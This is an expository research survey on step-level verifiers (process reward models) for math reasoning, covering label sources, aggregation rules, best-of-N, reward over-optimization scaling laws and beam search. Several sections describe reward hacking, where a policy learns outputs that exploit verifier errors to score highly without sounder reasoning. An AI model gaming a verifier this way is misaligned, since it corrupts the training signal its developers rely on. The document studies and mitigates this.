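# Optimizing against step-level verifiers in search and reinforcement learning

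## What a step-level verifier measures and how its scores are used

A step-level verifier, or process reward model (PRM), scores each step of a written solution, given the question and the steps before it. The solutions usually come from a language model working line by line towards an answer, and most of the research concerns mathematics. Researchers use the scores to choose among finished answers, to steer a search while an answer is still incomplete, or to train the language model. Each use favors text that the verifier scores highly, which at first also makes the output more accurate. With enough optimization, however, scores can rise without accuracy improving, because the verifier only estimates whether reasoning is sound and gives some unsound or empty text high scores.

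### One solution, cut into steps

Suppose a language model is given this problem: "A baker buys 5 boxes of 12 eggs, uses 18 eggs and packs the rest in sixes. How many packs does the baker fill?" The correct answer is 7. The model writes the solution below, and a verifier gives it these invented scores.

| Step | Text | Step score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 × 12 = 60, so the baker has 60 eggs. | 0.9 |
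| 2 | 60 − 18 = 48, so 48 eggs are left. | 0.2 |
| 3 | 48 ÷ 6 = 8. | 0.6 |
| 4 | The baker fills 8 packs. | 0.5 |

Step 2 is wrong, since 60 − 18 is 42. Step 3 divides correctly but divides the wrong number, and step 4 repeats the result.

The model that wrote the solution is called the policy. *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (Uesato, Kushman and colleagues, 2022) describes a policy as a map from the problem and the steps so far to the next step. The number in the last column is the step score, usually between 0 and 1. An outcome reward depends only on the final answer, which a program compares with a known answer or, for computer code, checks by running tests. The outcome reward for this solution is 0. It would have been 1 if the solution had ended in 7, regardless of the earlier lines.

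Verifiers are either discriminative or generative. A discriminative verifier outputs only a score, while a generative verifier first writes out a check of each step, which takes more computation, and then outputs a verdict.

The boundary between steps is a convention. Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023), in *Let's Verify Step by Step*, trained their policy to put each step on a new line. Many later systems split the text at blank lines. Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *ProcessBench*, found that blank lines divided solutions unevenly. Some solutions broke into short, logically incomplete fragments, while others packed several arguments into one paragraph. They had a second language model re-split every solution before anyone judged it.

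### Three sources of step labels

A verifier learns from solutions whose steps are already labelled, most directly by people. Lightman and colleagues, at OpenAI, collected PRM800K, a dataset of about 800,000 step labels on 75,000 solutions to 12,000 competition problems from MATH. Labellers marked a step neutral if it was correct, reasonable and easy to verify, positive if it also made progress towards the solution, and negative otherwise. When scoring solutions, the team counted neutral steps as good, so a correct step that made no progress could earn a high score. In an early phase, when labellers built solutions by choosing among candidate steps, some solutions had already got stuck in "endless sequences of neutral steps" that sounded reasonable but barely advanced.

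In the later phase, which produced most of the data, labelling stopped at the first negative step. After an error, it is unclear whether a later step should count as correct. Step 3 of the egg problem, for example, divides correctly but gets the wrong number. Uesato and colleagues had annotators mark the first major mistake, then labelled that step and every later one "incorrect". A "correct" label in their data therefore means that the solution contains no major mistake so far.

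Human marking is expensive. Wang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Math-Shepherd*, replaced it with Monte Carlo rollouts. From a given step, a language model writes N independent completions, and a program checks how many reach the known right answer. If a₁, …, a_N are the answers reached and a* is the right one, the label y of the step is one of these:

- soft label: y = (number of completions with aⱼ = a*) / N
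- hard label: y = 1 if at least one aⱼ = a*, and 0 otherwise

They used eight completions per step and trained on the hard version.

The remaining source is a strong language model acting as judge, which reads the solution and marks each step. Because a single reading is noisy, *ScalePRM* (Rahman, Gorantla and colleagues, 2025) had a judge check every solution 16 times and took a majority vote on each step. On 788 steps that the researchers annotated themselves, the vote matched their labels 89% of the time, compared with 76% for a single check. Showing the judge the right answer tended to make it approve flawed steps in solutions that ended correctly and reject sound steps in solutions that did not.

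These sources answer different questions. The table applies them to the egg problem, with invented rollout counts.

| Step | Is this step correct? | Is everything correct so far? | Completions reaching 7 | Soft label | Hard label |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | yes | yes | 7 of 8 | 0.875 | 1 |
| 2 | no | no | 1 of 8 | 0.125 | 1 |
| 3 | yes | no | 0 of 8 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | yes | no | 0 of 8 | 0 | 0 |

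One completion after step 2 happened to redo the subtraction, so the hard label marks step 2 as correct even though it contains the mistake. A stricter threshold would fix this label but mislabel correct steps on difficult problems, where most completions fail even from a correct step. In *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning*, Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025) tried thresholds from 1/8 to 7/8 and found that verifiers got worse as the threshold rose. They argue that training on rollouts produces a value model, which predicts eventual success, rather than a model that judges whether the current step is correct, as intended.

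The survey *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) makes the same distinction between correctness-based and value-based labels, and notes that a logically correct step need not raise the chance of a correct answer. The distinction matters when search or training optimizes against the scores, because a verifier of correctness can give high scores to correct steps that make no progress, and a verifier of eventual success can give a high score to a false step from which the policy usually recovers.

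### From step scores to one score per solution

An aggregation rule is a formula that combines a solution's step scores into one number, so that whole solutions can be compared. The table below lists the common rules for a solution with n steps scored r₁, …, rₙ, and applies them to the wrong solution above and to a shorter, correct one. The correct solution's two steps are "5 × 12 − 18 = 42, so 42 eggs are left" and "42 ÷ 6 = 7, so the baker fills 7 packs", each scored 0.95.

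| Rule | Formula | Wrong solution, 4 steps | Correct solution, 2 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | r₁ + … + rₙ | 2.20 | 1.90 |
| Mean | (r₁ + … + rₙ) / n | 0.55 | 0.95 |
| Product | r₁ × … × rₙ | 0.054 | 0.90 |
| Minimum | min(r₁, …, rₙ) | 0.20 | 0.95 |
| Last value | rₙ | 0.50 | 0.95 |

Only the sum ranks the wrong solution higher, because that solution has more steps. A sum grows with every extra step that scores above zero, and a mean grows with every extra step that scores above the current average. Extra steps can never raise a product or a minimum, so those rules tend to favor solutions with fewer steps. Using only the last score ignores the earlier steps, except to the extent that the last score already reflects them.

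Lightman and colleagues chose the product of the step scores because it equals the probability that the whole solution is correct, if each score is the probability that a step is correct given that the earlier ones are. They noted that the product is slightly biased against long solutions. Ten steps at 0.95 each give 0.60, and twenty give 0.36. Using the minimum instead made little difference in their tests. With neutral steps counted as good, selecting solutions by product gave a right answer on 78.2% of problems, compared with 77.6% for the minimum.

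The choice of aggregation rule matters for verifiers trained on rollout labels. Each score already predicts whether the whole solution will succeed, so the predictions overlap and multiplying them makes no sense. Zhang and colleagues found that the last step's score worked best for these verifiers, while the product and the minimum worked better for verifiers trained on human or judge labels. Papers still vary in the rule they use. *The Weakest Link Tells It All* (2026) follows earlier papers in using the product for verifiers trained as yes-or-no classifiers and the minimum for those with real-valued scores. As a result, verifiers being compared often differ in their aggregation rules as well.

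### Selection, search and training

Best-of-N is the mildest use of a verifier. The policy generates N complete solutions, and the one the verifier scores highest becomes the answer. This does not change the policy, and the verifier can only select from those N solutions.

Beam search optimizes more strongly against the verifier. It extends several partial solutions by one step, keeps only the highest-scored ones, and repeats. Because this selection happens at every step, the verifier's errors can compound. Uesato and colleagues tried a simple form of this in 2022, choosing among candidates after each step instead of at the end, and the final-answer error rate rose by one to two percentage points.

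Reinforcement learning optimizes against the verifier's scores most strongly. The policy writes solutions, the scores serve as rewards, and an algorithm adjusts the policy's parameters to make high-scoring output more likely. The return of a step is the total reward credited to it, usually the sum of all rewards from that step on. With the step scores of the egg problem as rewards, the return is 2.2 at step 1 and 1.1 at step 3. The advantage is how much better an output did than a baseline, which is commonly the average over several solutions to the same problem. Training makes outputs with positive advantage more likely. If the two egg solutions form such a group and the reward is the minimum step score, the correct solution has an advantage of +0.375 and the wrong one −0.375. If the reward is the sum, the correct solution has −0.15 and the wrong one +0.15, so training would make the wrong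 solution more likely.

Let V be the verifier's score for a solution, and let C be 1 if the solution is correct and 0 if it is not. Most experiments judge correctness by the final answer, though a stricter standard would also require every step to be sound. Stronger optimization, through more samples, a wider search or longer training, raises average V because the procedure selects for it. Average C usually rises too at first. Over-optimization begins when average V keeps rising but average C stalls or falls. An exploit is a pattern in the output that earns a high V without better reasoning, and a policy learning one in training is called reward hacking.

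Stronger optimization against a verifier is more likely to exploit its errors. Suppose one in a hundred of a policy's solutions is wrong but gets a score near 1 from the verifier. Ten samples contain such a solution about 10% of the time. A thousand samples almost certainly contain one, and best-of-N will return it if no correct solution scores higher. Training can also make these rare solutions common. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (Pan, Liang and Lin, 2026) explains that as training changes the policy, its output moves away from the text the verifier learned from, so the verifier has to extrapolate. A verifier that works well for selection may therefore not provide a good training signal, as Gao, Xu and colleagues found in *On Designing Effective RL Reward at Training Time for LLM Reasoning* (2024).

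### Why researchers wanted step scores

An outcome reward carries little information. It gives a long failed solution a single 0 without showing which line is wrong, and on hard problems nearly every solution fails. Step scores give feedback on each line and locate the error. They also address solutions that reach the right answer by accident. Uesato and colleagues give an example in which a character changes her face mask twice on each of three daily outings, and the model must count the masks she uses in two days. Its solution claims that "there are 2 days in a day" but still reaches the correct answer of 12.

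The DeepMind study was the first broad comparison of feedback on each step with feedback on the final answer, using grade-school word problems from a dataset called GSM8K. The two kinds of feedback led to similar error rates on final answers. With majority voting over 96 samples, a model trained by reinforcement learning on answers alone got 23.5% of problems wrong, and a model trained to imitate full human solutions got 22.3% wrong. Their reasoning differed more. Among solutions with a correct final answer, 19.8% of the first model's and 11.4% of the second's contained a wrong step, though these rates come from only 200 annotated problems per model and have wide error ranges. Using a step-level verifier in both training and selecting solutions lowered the rate to 3.8%. A verifier trained only on final answers, used the same way, gave a similar rate of 3.4%. Its predictions matched human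 step labels more often (85% of steps) than the outcome labels it was trained on (77%), perhaps because checking simple arithmetic is easier than predicting an answer. The researchers warned that this might not hold outside such problems.

Lightman and colleagues used the harder MATH problems and far more labels, and their step-level verifier also beat both majority voting and an outcome-trained verifier on final answers. It chose among as many as 1,860 solutions per problem, and its lead grew with the number of samples. On recent science and mathematics exams, with 100 samples per question, it reached 72.9%, against 63.8% for the outcome-trained verifier and 61.3% for majority voting. On the easiest fifth of the MATH problems, the outcome-trained verifier's accuracy fell slightly as the number of samples grew, an early sign of over-optimization, while the step-level verifier's accuracy did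 not fall. The study used the verifier only to select solutions, not to train the policy. Later in 2023, Wang and colleagues trained Mistral, a 7-billion-parameter model, against their rollout-trained verifier. This raised its accuracy on GSM8K from 77.9% to 84.1%, compared with 81.8% for training against an outcome-trained verifier. For some time, results like these made step scores look like the better reward for every use.

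### How well verifiers find the first wrong step

Best-of-N accuracy is an indirect test of a verifier, since a flawed solution with the right answer counts as a success. ProcessBench, which Zheng and colleagues at Alibaba's Qwen team released in December 2024, directly tests whether a verifier can find the errors in a solution. It contains 3,400 solutions to problems ranging from grade-school to olympiad level, and human experts marked the earliest error in each or labeled it error-free. Solutions with right answers but wrong steps were common on hard problems. Only 3.5% of the right-answer solutions on GSM8K contained an error, compared with 51.8% on Omni-MATH, the hardest of the four problem sets.

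A verifier has to name the first wrong step or declare the solution clean. For verifiers that output numbers, researchers set a threshold and take the first step below it. *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* (2026), for example, uses 0.5. The benchmark's F1 score is the harmonic mean of the accuracy on flawed solutions, E, and the accuracy on clean ones, C:

F1 = 2 × E × C / (E + C)

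A verifier that approves everything gets E = 0 and therefore F1 = 0. One verifier in Zhang and colleagues' comparison came close to this on Omni-MATH, scoring 95.0% on clean solutions and 4.0% on flawed ones, for an F1 of 7.7.

The newest figures in the table come from *GPRM* (Zhang, Jiao and colleagues, 2026), whose verifier also uses the steps after the one it scores.

| Verifier | Reported by | Average F1 |
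|---|---|---|
| Math-Shepherd, 7B, rollout labels | Zheng and colleagues, 2024 | 31.5 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B trained on PRM800K | Zheng and colleagues, 2024 | 56.5 |
| GPT-4o, prompted as a judge | Zheng and colleagues, 2024 | 61.9 |
| o1-mini, prompted as a judge | Zheng and colleagues, 2024 | 87.9 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B | Zhang, Zheng and colleagues, 2025 | 73.5 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B | Zhang, Zheng and colleagues, 2025 | 78.3 |
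| ScalePRM, 14B | Rahman and colleagues, 2025 | 67.5 |
| GenPRM-7B | Zhang, Jiao and colleagues, 2026 | 74.3 |
| GPRM-14B | Zhang, Jiao and colleagues, 2026 | 75.8 |

In the table, B stands for billions of parameters. The large jump came in January 2025, when the Qwen team kept only the training solutions where rollouts and a judge agreed on where the error was. In their trial of the method, that was about 40% of the data. The dedicated verifiers in the table have improved little since then, though they have become smaller and labeling their training data takes fewer resources. In a September 2026 comparison in *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation*, Qwen2.5-Math-PRM was still the strongest overall. The highest score in the table is from o1-mini, a general reasoning model from 2024, so a current frontier model would probably score higher as a judge.

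On Omni-MATH, GPRM-14B locates the first error in 72.5% of flawed solutions and accepts 78.3% of error-free ones, so an average in the mid-seventies still leaves many errors. Flagging the wrong step is a milder failure than missing the error, because the solution still gets a low score. When Zhang, Jiao and colleagues withheld the later steps from their verifier, it identified the right step in 49.2% of cases, a wrong one in 37.6%, and none in 13.2%. Flawed solutions are generally harder to judge than error-free ones, as *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (2026) also reports, and the hardest are those with correct answers. Of the open verifiers that the Qwen team tested on such solutions in 2025, only its own two caught more than half, at 53.9% and 58.1%.

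All of these figures describe performance on ordinary text. The solutions in ProcessBench are samples from twelve open models, and nobody selected the solutions or trained the models to score well with a verifier. The benchmark measures how often a verifier errs on such samples, not how easily a search or a training run would find the errors. Even mild selection can change how verifiers rank. Zhang, Zheng and colleagues trained verifiers on human, judge and rollout labels and compared them on ProcessBench and in best-of-8 selection. On ProcessBench, the verifier trained on human labels scored 56.5, ahead of those trained on judge labels (46.5) and rollout labels (40.1). In best-of-8 selection the order was reversed, with average accuracies of 64.9% for human labels, 65.3% for judge labels and 65.9% for rollout labels. These gaps are small, and a majority vote over the same eight solutions,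 without a verifier, reached 66.2%.

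## Best-of-N: choosing the highest-scored complete solution

Once an aggregation rule combines the step scores, a step-level verifier works in best-of-N like a whole-answer reward model, which gives each finished answer a single score. Most of the theory and many of the experiments concern whole-answer reward models, but both kinds share the central problem that the highest of many imperfect scores is usually too high.

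### Why the winning score is usually too high

A solution's score is its true quality plus an error. Even if the errors average out to zero across all of the policy's solutions, the winner's error is positive on average, because a solution can reach the top by being good or by being overrated, and most winners are some of both. Drawing more samples finds better solutions but also larger overestimates by the verifier.

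Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, work out a simple case. If quality and error are independent and both follow normal distributions, the share of each rise in score that reflects real quality is

Var(quality) / (Var(quality) + Var(error))

If the verifier's errors vary as much as solution quality does, half of the gain in score is a gain in quality, so quality still rises with N. Quality can fall only if the errors follow a different pattern.

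One such pattern is a rare wrong solution with a very high score. Suppose 10% of a policy's solutions are right and score 0.9, ordinary wrong ones score 0.5, and one solution in 1,000 is wrong but scores 0.99. Best-of-N returns a right solution if the samples include at least one right solution and none of the rare wrong ones. The chance of drawing no rare wrong solution is 0.999^N, and the chance of drawing only ordinary wrong ones is 0.899^N, so

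accuracy = 0.999^N − 0.899^N

| N | Chance of drawing a rare wrong solution | Average winning score | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 0.54 | 10.0% |
| 10 | 1.0% | 0.76 | 64.5% |
| 44 | 4.3% | 0.90 | 94.8% |
| 100 | 9.5% | 0.91 | 90.5% |
| 1,000 | 63.2% | 0.96 | 36.8% |

Accuracy peaks at N = 44 and then falls as over-optimization sets in. The winning score keeps rising, so it doesn't reveal the decline. The verifier would also do well on an ordinary test, since it scores a right solution above a randomly chosen wrong one 99.9% of the time.

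*Whether or Where?* (Gui, Shao and colleagues, 2026) shows that best-of-N depends almost entirely on the top 1/N of scores. At N = 64, about half of the selected solutions come from the top 1%. A scoring fault in the top 0.1% therefore has little effect until N approaches 1,000. Researchers often evaluate verifiers with best-of-8, which cannot show how the verifiers would perform with a thousand samples.

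### How far selection moves the output

Selection changes the distribution of outputs even though the policy's parameters stay the same. Researchers measure the change with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is the logarithm of the ratio of an output's new probability to its old one, averaged over outputs drawn from the new distribution. It is zero if the distribution hasn't changed.

For best-of-N, the calculation is short. A solution that outscores a fraction u of the policy's solutions wins if the other N − 1 samples all score lower, which has probability u^(N−1). Any of the N samples could be the winner, so selection makes this solution N × u^(N−1) times as likely as before. Averaging the logarithm of that ratio over the winners gives

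KL = log N − (N − 1)/N

This formula is exact if no output repeats and no two scores tie. Otherwise it is an upper bound, and *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (2024) lists it as an upper bound. With natural logarithms, it gives 1.4 at N = 10, 3.6 at N = 100 and 5.9 at N = 1,000.

The divergence grows slowly, but selection can be unsafe even when the divergence is small. Best-of-N can raise a text's probability from ε to as much as 1 − (1 − ε)^N, which for a rare text is up to N times the original. This limit also underlies a bound in *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* (2024). In the example, the rare wrong solutions rise from 0.1% of outputs to 63.2% at N = 1,000.

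### Which errors make accuracy fall

Whether accuracy eventually falls depends on how common very large errors are. Gui and colleagues analyze a model in which quality has a maximum and the errors are independent of it:

- With normally distributed errors, best-of-N keeps improving towards the maximum quality.
- With Laplace errors, for which large values are more common, it levels off below the maximum.
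- With still heavier tails, such as those of Student's t-distribution, it eventually returns to the quality of a random sample.

When scoring errors are heavy-tailed, an extreme score nearly always comes from an extreme error, which is almost as likely on a poor solution as on a good one. If errors are largest on poor solutions, even normally distributed errors can make best-of-N perform worse than random selection.

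Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026), in *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*, instead compare the scores of right and wrong answers directly. Suppose both sets of scores are normal, with means μ_c and μ_w and standard deviations σ_c and σ_w. If right answers score higher on average but wrong answers vary more, accuracy first rises and then falls. The highest wrong score catches up with the highest right score at roughly

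N* = exp( (μ_c − μ_w)² / (2(σ_w − σ_c)²) )

If the means differ by 1 and the standard deviations by 0.3, N* is about 260. Halving the difference between the means lowers N* to about 4.

Real reward models often have this pattern. Yano and colleagues used six whole-answer reward models to score 10,000 answers for each of 2,878 pairings of a problem with a language model. Right answers scored higher on average, but the scores of wrong answers often had larger variance. They take this as evidence that over-optimization is frequent.

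Gui and colleagues rarely found that the highest-scored answers were less accurate than average. They tested 13 reward models on five tasks, with 32 answers per question, and checked whether answers in the top eighth by score were right less often than average. This happened in six of the 65 combinations of model and task, all in code generation. Only one had a clear peak in accuracy followed by a decline, which was 5.9 percentage points between N = 2 and N = 32. In three others, any selection reduced accuracy, which fell by 7.6 to 17.1 points. On mathematics problems with up to 256 answers each, they found no statistically clear decline when the reward model saw both question and answer.

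Both results can be right, because a larger variance among wrong answers may cause a decline only when N is far above 32 or 256. For mathematics at ordinary sample sizes, the direct measurements are the better guide, and they suggest that it is usually safe to select solutions with whole-answer reward models.

### Scaling laws for over-optimization

The best-known measurements of over-optimization come from a 2022 study by Gao and colleagues at OpenAI of whole-answer reward models, which predict which of two responses people prefer. Collecting enough human judgments was too expensive, so the researchers used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human judges. They trained smaller "proxy" models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on the gold model's labels for pairs of responses. They then optimized GPT-3 policies against a proxy and measured how the gold model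 scored the policies' responses.

The gold score rose and then fell. With d as the square root of the KL divergence from the original policy, these formulas fitted the change in gold score:

- best-of-N: R = d(α − βd)
- reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β log d)

Here α describes the initial gain and β the strength of over-optimization, and both can differ between the two methods. The best-of-N curve peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to its starting level at twice that distance, where the KL divergence is four times its value at the peak. The researchers chose this formula using data up to N = 1,000, and it then correctly predicted results up to N = 60,000. Larger proxies and more training data gave better gold scores. A larger policy gained less from optimization but peaked at almost the same divergence.

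Reinforcement learning needed a much larger KL divergence than best-of-N, both to improve the gold score and to over-optimize. The same divergence therefore does not represent the same amount of optimization in the two methods. Plotting gold scores against proxy scores made the methods look more alike, with reinforcement learning reaching a somewhat higher peak gold score.

The 2022 study did not find a clear formula for the effect of training data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, supply one. Let M be the number of labelled comparisons, K the allowed KL divergence, σ the standard deviation of true reward, and p the share of all possible responses that are relevant to a given prompt. In their model, the gain in true reward is at most

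σ × √(2 × min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

The first limit, K, reproduces the square-root rise that Gao and colleagues observed. The second arises because M comparisons involve at most 2M responses, and the data don't help to rank the others. No method can do better than finding the best of those 2M, and the maximum of 2M normal variables grows only with the square root of the logarithm of 2M.

Optimization therefore stops helping once K reaches about log(pM), and going further risks over-optimization. For best-of-N, K is close to log N, so the useful number of samples grows at most in proportion to the number of comparisons. The gain grows far more slowly, and going from a thousand relevant comparisons to a million raises its limit by only about 40%.

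To test this, Aouad and colleagues used a gold model with 70 billion parameters and proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion. They trained the proxies on 600 to 300,000 comparisons and applied best-of-N with up to 8,192 responses per prompt. For the smallest proxy, √(log M) explained 99.2% of the variation in the peak gold score, log M explained 99.0%, and M itself explained 57.1%. These results rule out growth in proportion to M but barely distinguish between the two logarithmic formulas for that proxy. The fits describe the height of the peak, not the N at which it occurs. Neither scaling-law study used step labels, so the constants do not apply to step-level verifiers.

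### Evidence from step-level verifiers

Results for step-level verifiers are mixed, even among those trained on the same human labels. In *Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally can be More Effective than Scaling Model Parameters* (2024), Snell, Lee and colleagues trained a verifier on PRM800K and used it to select solutions from PaLM 2, a Google language model. They found the verifier easy to exploit, even with best-of-N. They suspected distribution shift, because the solutions in PRM800K came from GPT-4 and looked different from PaLM 2's, so they replaced the verifier with one trained on PaLM 2 rollouts. On easy problems, with up to 256 samples, best-of-N showed no over-optimization against the new verifier, although beam search did.

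In *Stop Summation*, Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025) had more success with PRM800K. They trained a verifier on it, starting from Qwen2.5-Math-7B, and used the verifier to select among 1,024 solutions per problem from a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model. This test came before the paper's main subject, a training method called PURE.

| Method | GSM8K | MATH |
|---|---|---|
| One sample | 83.9% | 42.4% |
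| Majority vote over 1,024 | 89.7% | 57.4% |
| PURE's verifier, best of 1,024 | 91.6% | 62.6% |

This policy was not GPT-4 either, so a policy mismatch does not always make a verifier ineffective. The newer verifier started from a model specialized in mathematics, which may have helped it generalize, and the two teams also aggregated step scores differently. The test shows that a step-level verifier can still be useful with a thousand samples, but the comparison gives only one value of N, so accuracy may have peaked at a smaller one.

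Averaging accuracy over N can also hide a decline at large N. *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* reports best-of-N accuracy averaged over five values of N from 8 to 128. A verifier whose accuracy peaked at N = 32 could have the same average as one whose accuracy was still improving at N = 128.

### The aggregation rule decides which wrong answers win

Best-of-N selects wrong solutions that the aggregation rule scores too highly. The invented example below has one correct solution and four wrong ones, with the winning score under each rule in bold.

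| Solution | Sum | Mean | Product | Minimum | Last |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct: 6 steps at 0.9 | 5.40 | 0.90 | 0.53 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Wrong: 18 steps at 0.98, an error at 0.2, a last step at 0.85 | **18.69** | **0.93** | 0.12 | 0.20 | 0.85 |
| Wrong: a single step at 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 | **0.75** | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Wrong: 6 steps at 0.91, error missed | 5.46 | 0.91 | 0.57 | **0.91** | 0.91 |
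| Wrong: 4 steps at 0.9, an error at 0.2, a last step at 0.97 | 4.77 | 0.80 | 0.13 | 0.20 | **0.97** |

If a solution's score is the sum or mean of its step scores, high scores on other steps can outweigh a low score on a wrong step. If only the last step's score is used, low scores on earlier steps are ignored. A wrong solution can therefore win under any of these rules even when the verifier has detected its error. With the minimum, a wrong solution wins only if the verifier misses every error in it. The product also penalizes a detected error heavily, but it is biased against long solutions, so a one-step solution can win.

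Selecting by the minimum step score may depend more on the answer than on the reasoning. Zhang and colleagues found that, in many existing verifiers, a large share of the lowest step scores fell on the step that states the final answer. Snell and colleagues selected by the last step's score, which worked better than the minimum or the product for their rollout-trained verifier. Even with only its last score used, this verifier outperformed one trained only on final answers, so they suggest that step labels may help mainly by improving what the verifier learns.

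In *StrictPRMBench*, Zheng (2026) isolated the effect of the rule by applying each rule to the same solutions with the same verifier. Each problem had 32 solutions. Zheng deleted one step from a copy of a solution, replaced another candidate with the shortened copy, and checked whether the winner changed. Across seven verifiers and two sets of problems, the rate of changed winners was 9.6 percentage points higher under the product than under the geometric mean, which corrects the product for length. It was 10.1 points higher than under the minimum and 12.7 points higher than under the last value. For a verifier from the Qwen team, the difference from the geometric mean was only one or two points and not statistically clear.

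The effect on final answers was much smaller. On 500 unedited MATH problems, the product and the geometric mean chose different solutions for 216, but the solutions the Qwen verifier selected were correct for 372 problems with the product and 369 with the geometric mean.

### Safer ways to select

The simplest remedy is to draw fewer samples. Gui and colleagues chose a limit on N using answers already marked right or wrong, then tested it on separate questions. On the six combinations with a faulty top eighth, the limit raised accuracy by 9.2 points compared with always using 32 samples. Yano and colleagues estimate N* without marked answers by assuming the scores form two groups and the higher-scoring group is right. Stopping early improved accuracy where over-optimization occurred, but not where accuracy was still rising.

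Another remedy is to use agreement among answers. A majority vote picks the most common final answer and ignores the verifier. Answer-weighted voting, which *The Hidden Bias of Process Reward Models* (2026) describes, adds up the scores of all solutions that reach the same answer:

V(a) = sum of the scores of all solutions with final answer a

In the earlier example, 1,000 samples contain about 100 right solutions, whose scores total 90. A rare wrong solution adds only 0.99, so it no longer decides the result. Ordinary wrong solutions score 0.5 each, so they would outvote the right answer only if more than 180 of them shared one answer. A plain majority vote would fail with just over 100.

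Snell and colleagues used this method in their main experiments. *SCAN* (2025) likewise found that votes weighted by the minimum or last step score did better than choosing the solution with the highest minimum step score. Voting fails when the policy repeats the same mistake, and more samples then make the failure more certain. *Best-of-Majority* (2025) proves that, in the worst case, weighted voting can stay well short of the best answer even if every score is accurate, because a common mediocre answer outvotes a rare good one.

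Regularized selection limits the influence of the highest scores without requiring answers to agree. Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, first show why best-of-N needs such a limit. Let ε² be the verifier's mean squared error on the policy's ordinary output. Let C measure how much the policy's distribution would have to change to match a better one, so that C is large when good solutions are rare. For rewards between 0 and 1, and once N is large enough relative to C, the shortfall of best-of-N from the better distribution is at most a constant times

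C × log(1/ε) / N + √(N × ε²)

The first term falls with N because good solutions become easier to find. The second rises because selection can make a wrongly scored solution up to N times as likely. The researchers also construct cases in which this growing loss occurs. Even with the best N, the worst-case shortfall is proportional to ε^(2/3), whereas the best possible method has a smaller one, proportional to ε.

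Their alternative, InferenceTimePessimism, samples a solution at random using weights instead of always taking the maximum. A solution with score r gets the weight

w = max{0, (r − λ)/β}

The parameter β sets how cautious the algorithm is, and the algorithm chooses λ so that the average weight is 1. It never selects solutions that score below λ. Above λ, the weight rises linearly with the score, so a slightly higher score only slightly raises the chance of selection.

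In the earlier example, with β = 0.02 and many samples, λ is about 0.70. A right solution gets a weight of 9.9 and a rare wrong one gets 14.4. Because right solutions are a hundred times as common as the rare wrong ones, the method returns a right solution 98.6% of the time, and drawing more samples does not reduce this. Accuracy falls to 90% at β = 0.001, and to 28% at β = 0.2 because the method is then close to random sampling.

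Huang and colleagues prove that, with a suitable β, the method's shortfall is at most a constant times √(C × ε²), which matches the best possible rate. For a fixed β, the guarantee holds for every sufficiently large N. On GSM8K, with a whole-answer reward model, best-of-N accuracy rose and then fell, while the regularized method avoided the decline. The best β depends on C and ε, which are usually unknown, so users need some problems with known answers to tune β.

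## Beam search and tree search: consulting the verifier at every step

Best-of-N can only return a solution that the policy generated in full. A step-level verifier can also score unfinished solutions, so a search can drop a bad start early and use the saved computation on better ones. But the search now uses the verifier's scores to choose what to keep at every step, and most search methods cannot undo a wrong choice.

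### Step-level beam search

*Scaling Flaws of Verifier-Guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning* (Yu, Li and Wang, 2025) describes the algorithm with two parameters, the number of candidates at each step (K) and the number kept (b).

1. The policy writes K candidates for the first step.
2. The verifier scores every candidate.
3. The search keeps the b highest-scored partial solutions and deletes the rest.
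4. The policy writes K/b continuations of each survivor, which again gives K candidates.
5. Steps 2 to 4 repeat until the survivors reach a final answer or a limit on length.
6. The verifier or a vote chooses among the b finished solutions.

With b = 1, this is greedy search. In the egg problem, beam search would probably drop the solution with "60 − 18 = 48" at its second step, where it scored 0.2, and the policy would instead write more continuations of solutions that subtracted correctly.

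Checking every step can raise the success rate without generating more text. Suppose a solution has ten steps, and each has a 70% chance of being right if the earlier ones are. A single solution is entirely right 2.8% of the time, and at least one of four independent solutions is right 10.8% of the time. A greedy search that generates four candidates per step produces the same amount of text as those four solutions. With a perfect verifier, it fails only if all four candidates for some step are wrong, so it succeeds 92% of the time.

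*Provable Test-Time Scaling for Beam Search in LLM Reasoning* (He, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) proves a version of this advantage. Guarantees for best-of-N depend on how rarely the policy writes the whole correct solution, and they can get exponentially worse as solutions get longer. In the paper's guarantee for beam search, the main part of the search computation depends on how rarely the policy writes each correct token, and it grows only polynomially with length. The search ranks partial solutions by the policy's probabilities, so the result doesn't cover errors in a verifier's step scores. The result also assumes that the beginning of the correct solution is always more probable than any other beginning of the same length, which is a strong condition for a hard problem.

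### How pruning errors compound

A partial solution is valid if the policy can still reach the right answer from it. If the search deletes every valid partial solution, it can no longer reach the right answer. If each pruning step keeps at least one valid partial solution with probability s, then at least one remains after T pruning steps with probability s^T.

| Chance of surviving one cut | 10 cuts | 20 cuts | 40 cuts |
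|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.90 | 0.82 | 0.67 |
| 0.97 | 0.74 | 0.54 | 0.30 |
| 0.95 | 0.60 | 0.36 | 0.13 |

A verifier that keeps a valid path 97% of the time therefore loses every valid path in nearly half of all 20-step searches.

The same arithmetic suggests why beam search can beat independent sampling when samples are few but fall behind when there are many. In the ten-step example, a survival chance of 0.97 per cut lowers the greedy search's success rate from 92% to 68%, still far above the 10.8% for four independent solutions. But if more candidates don't improve the survival chance, the search can never exceed 74%. Independent sampling has no such ceiling, and 47 solutions already include a right one 74% of the time, though that figure doesn't account for the difficulty of picking it out.

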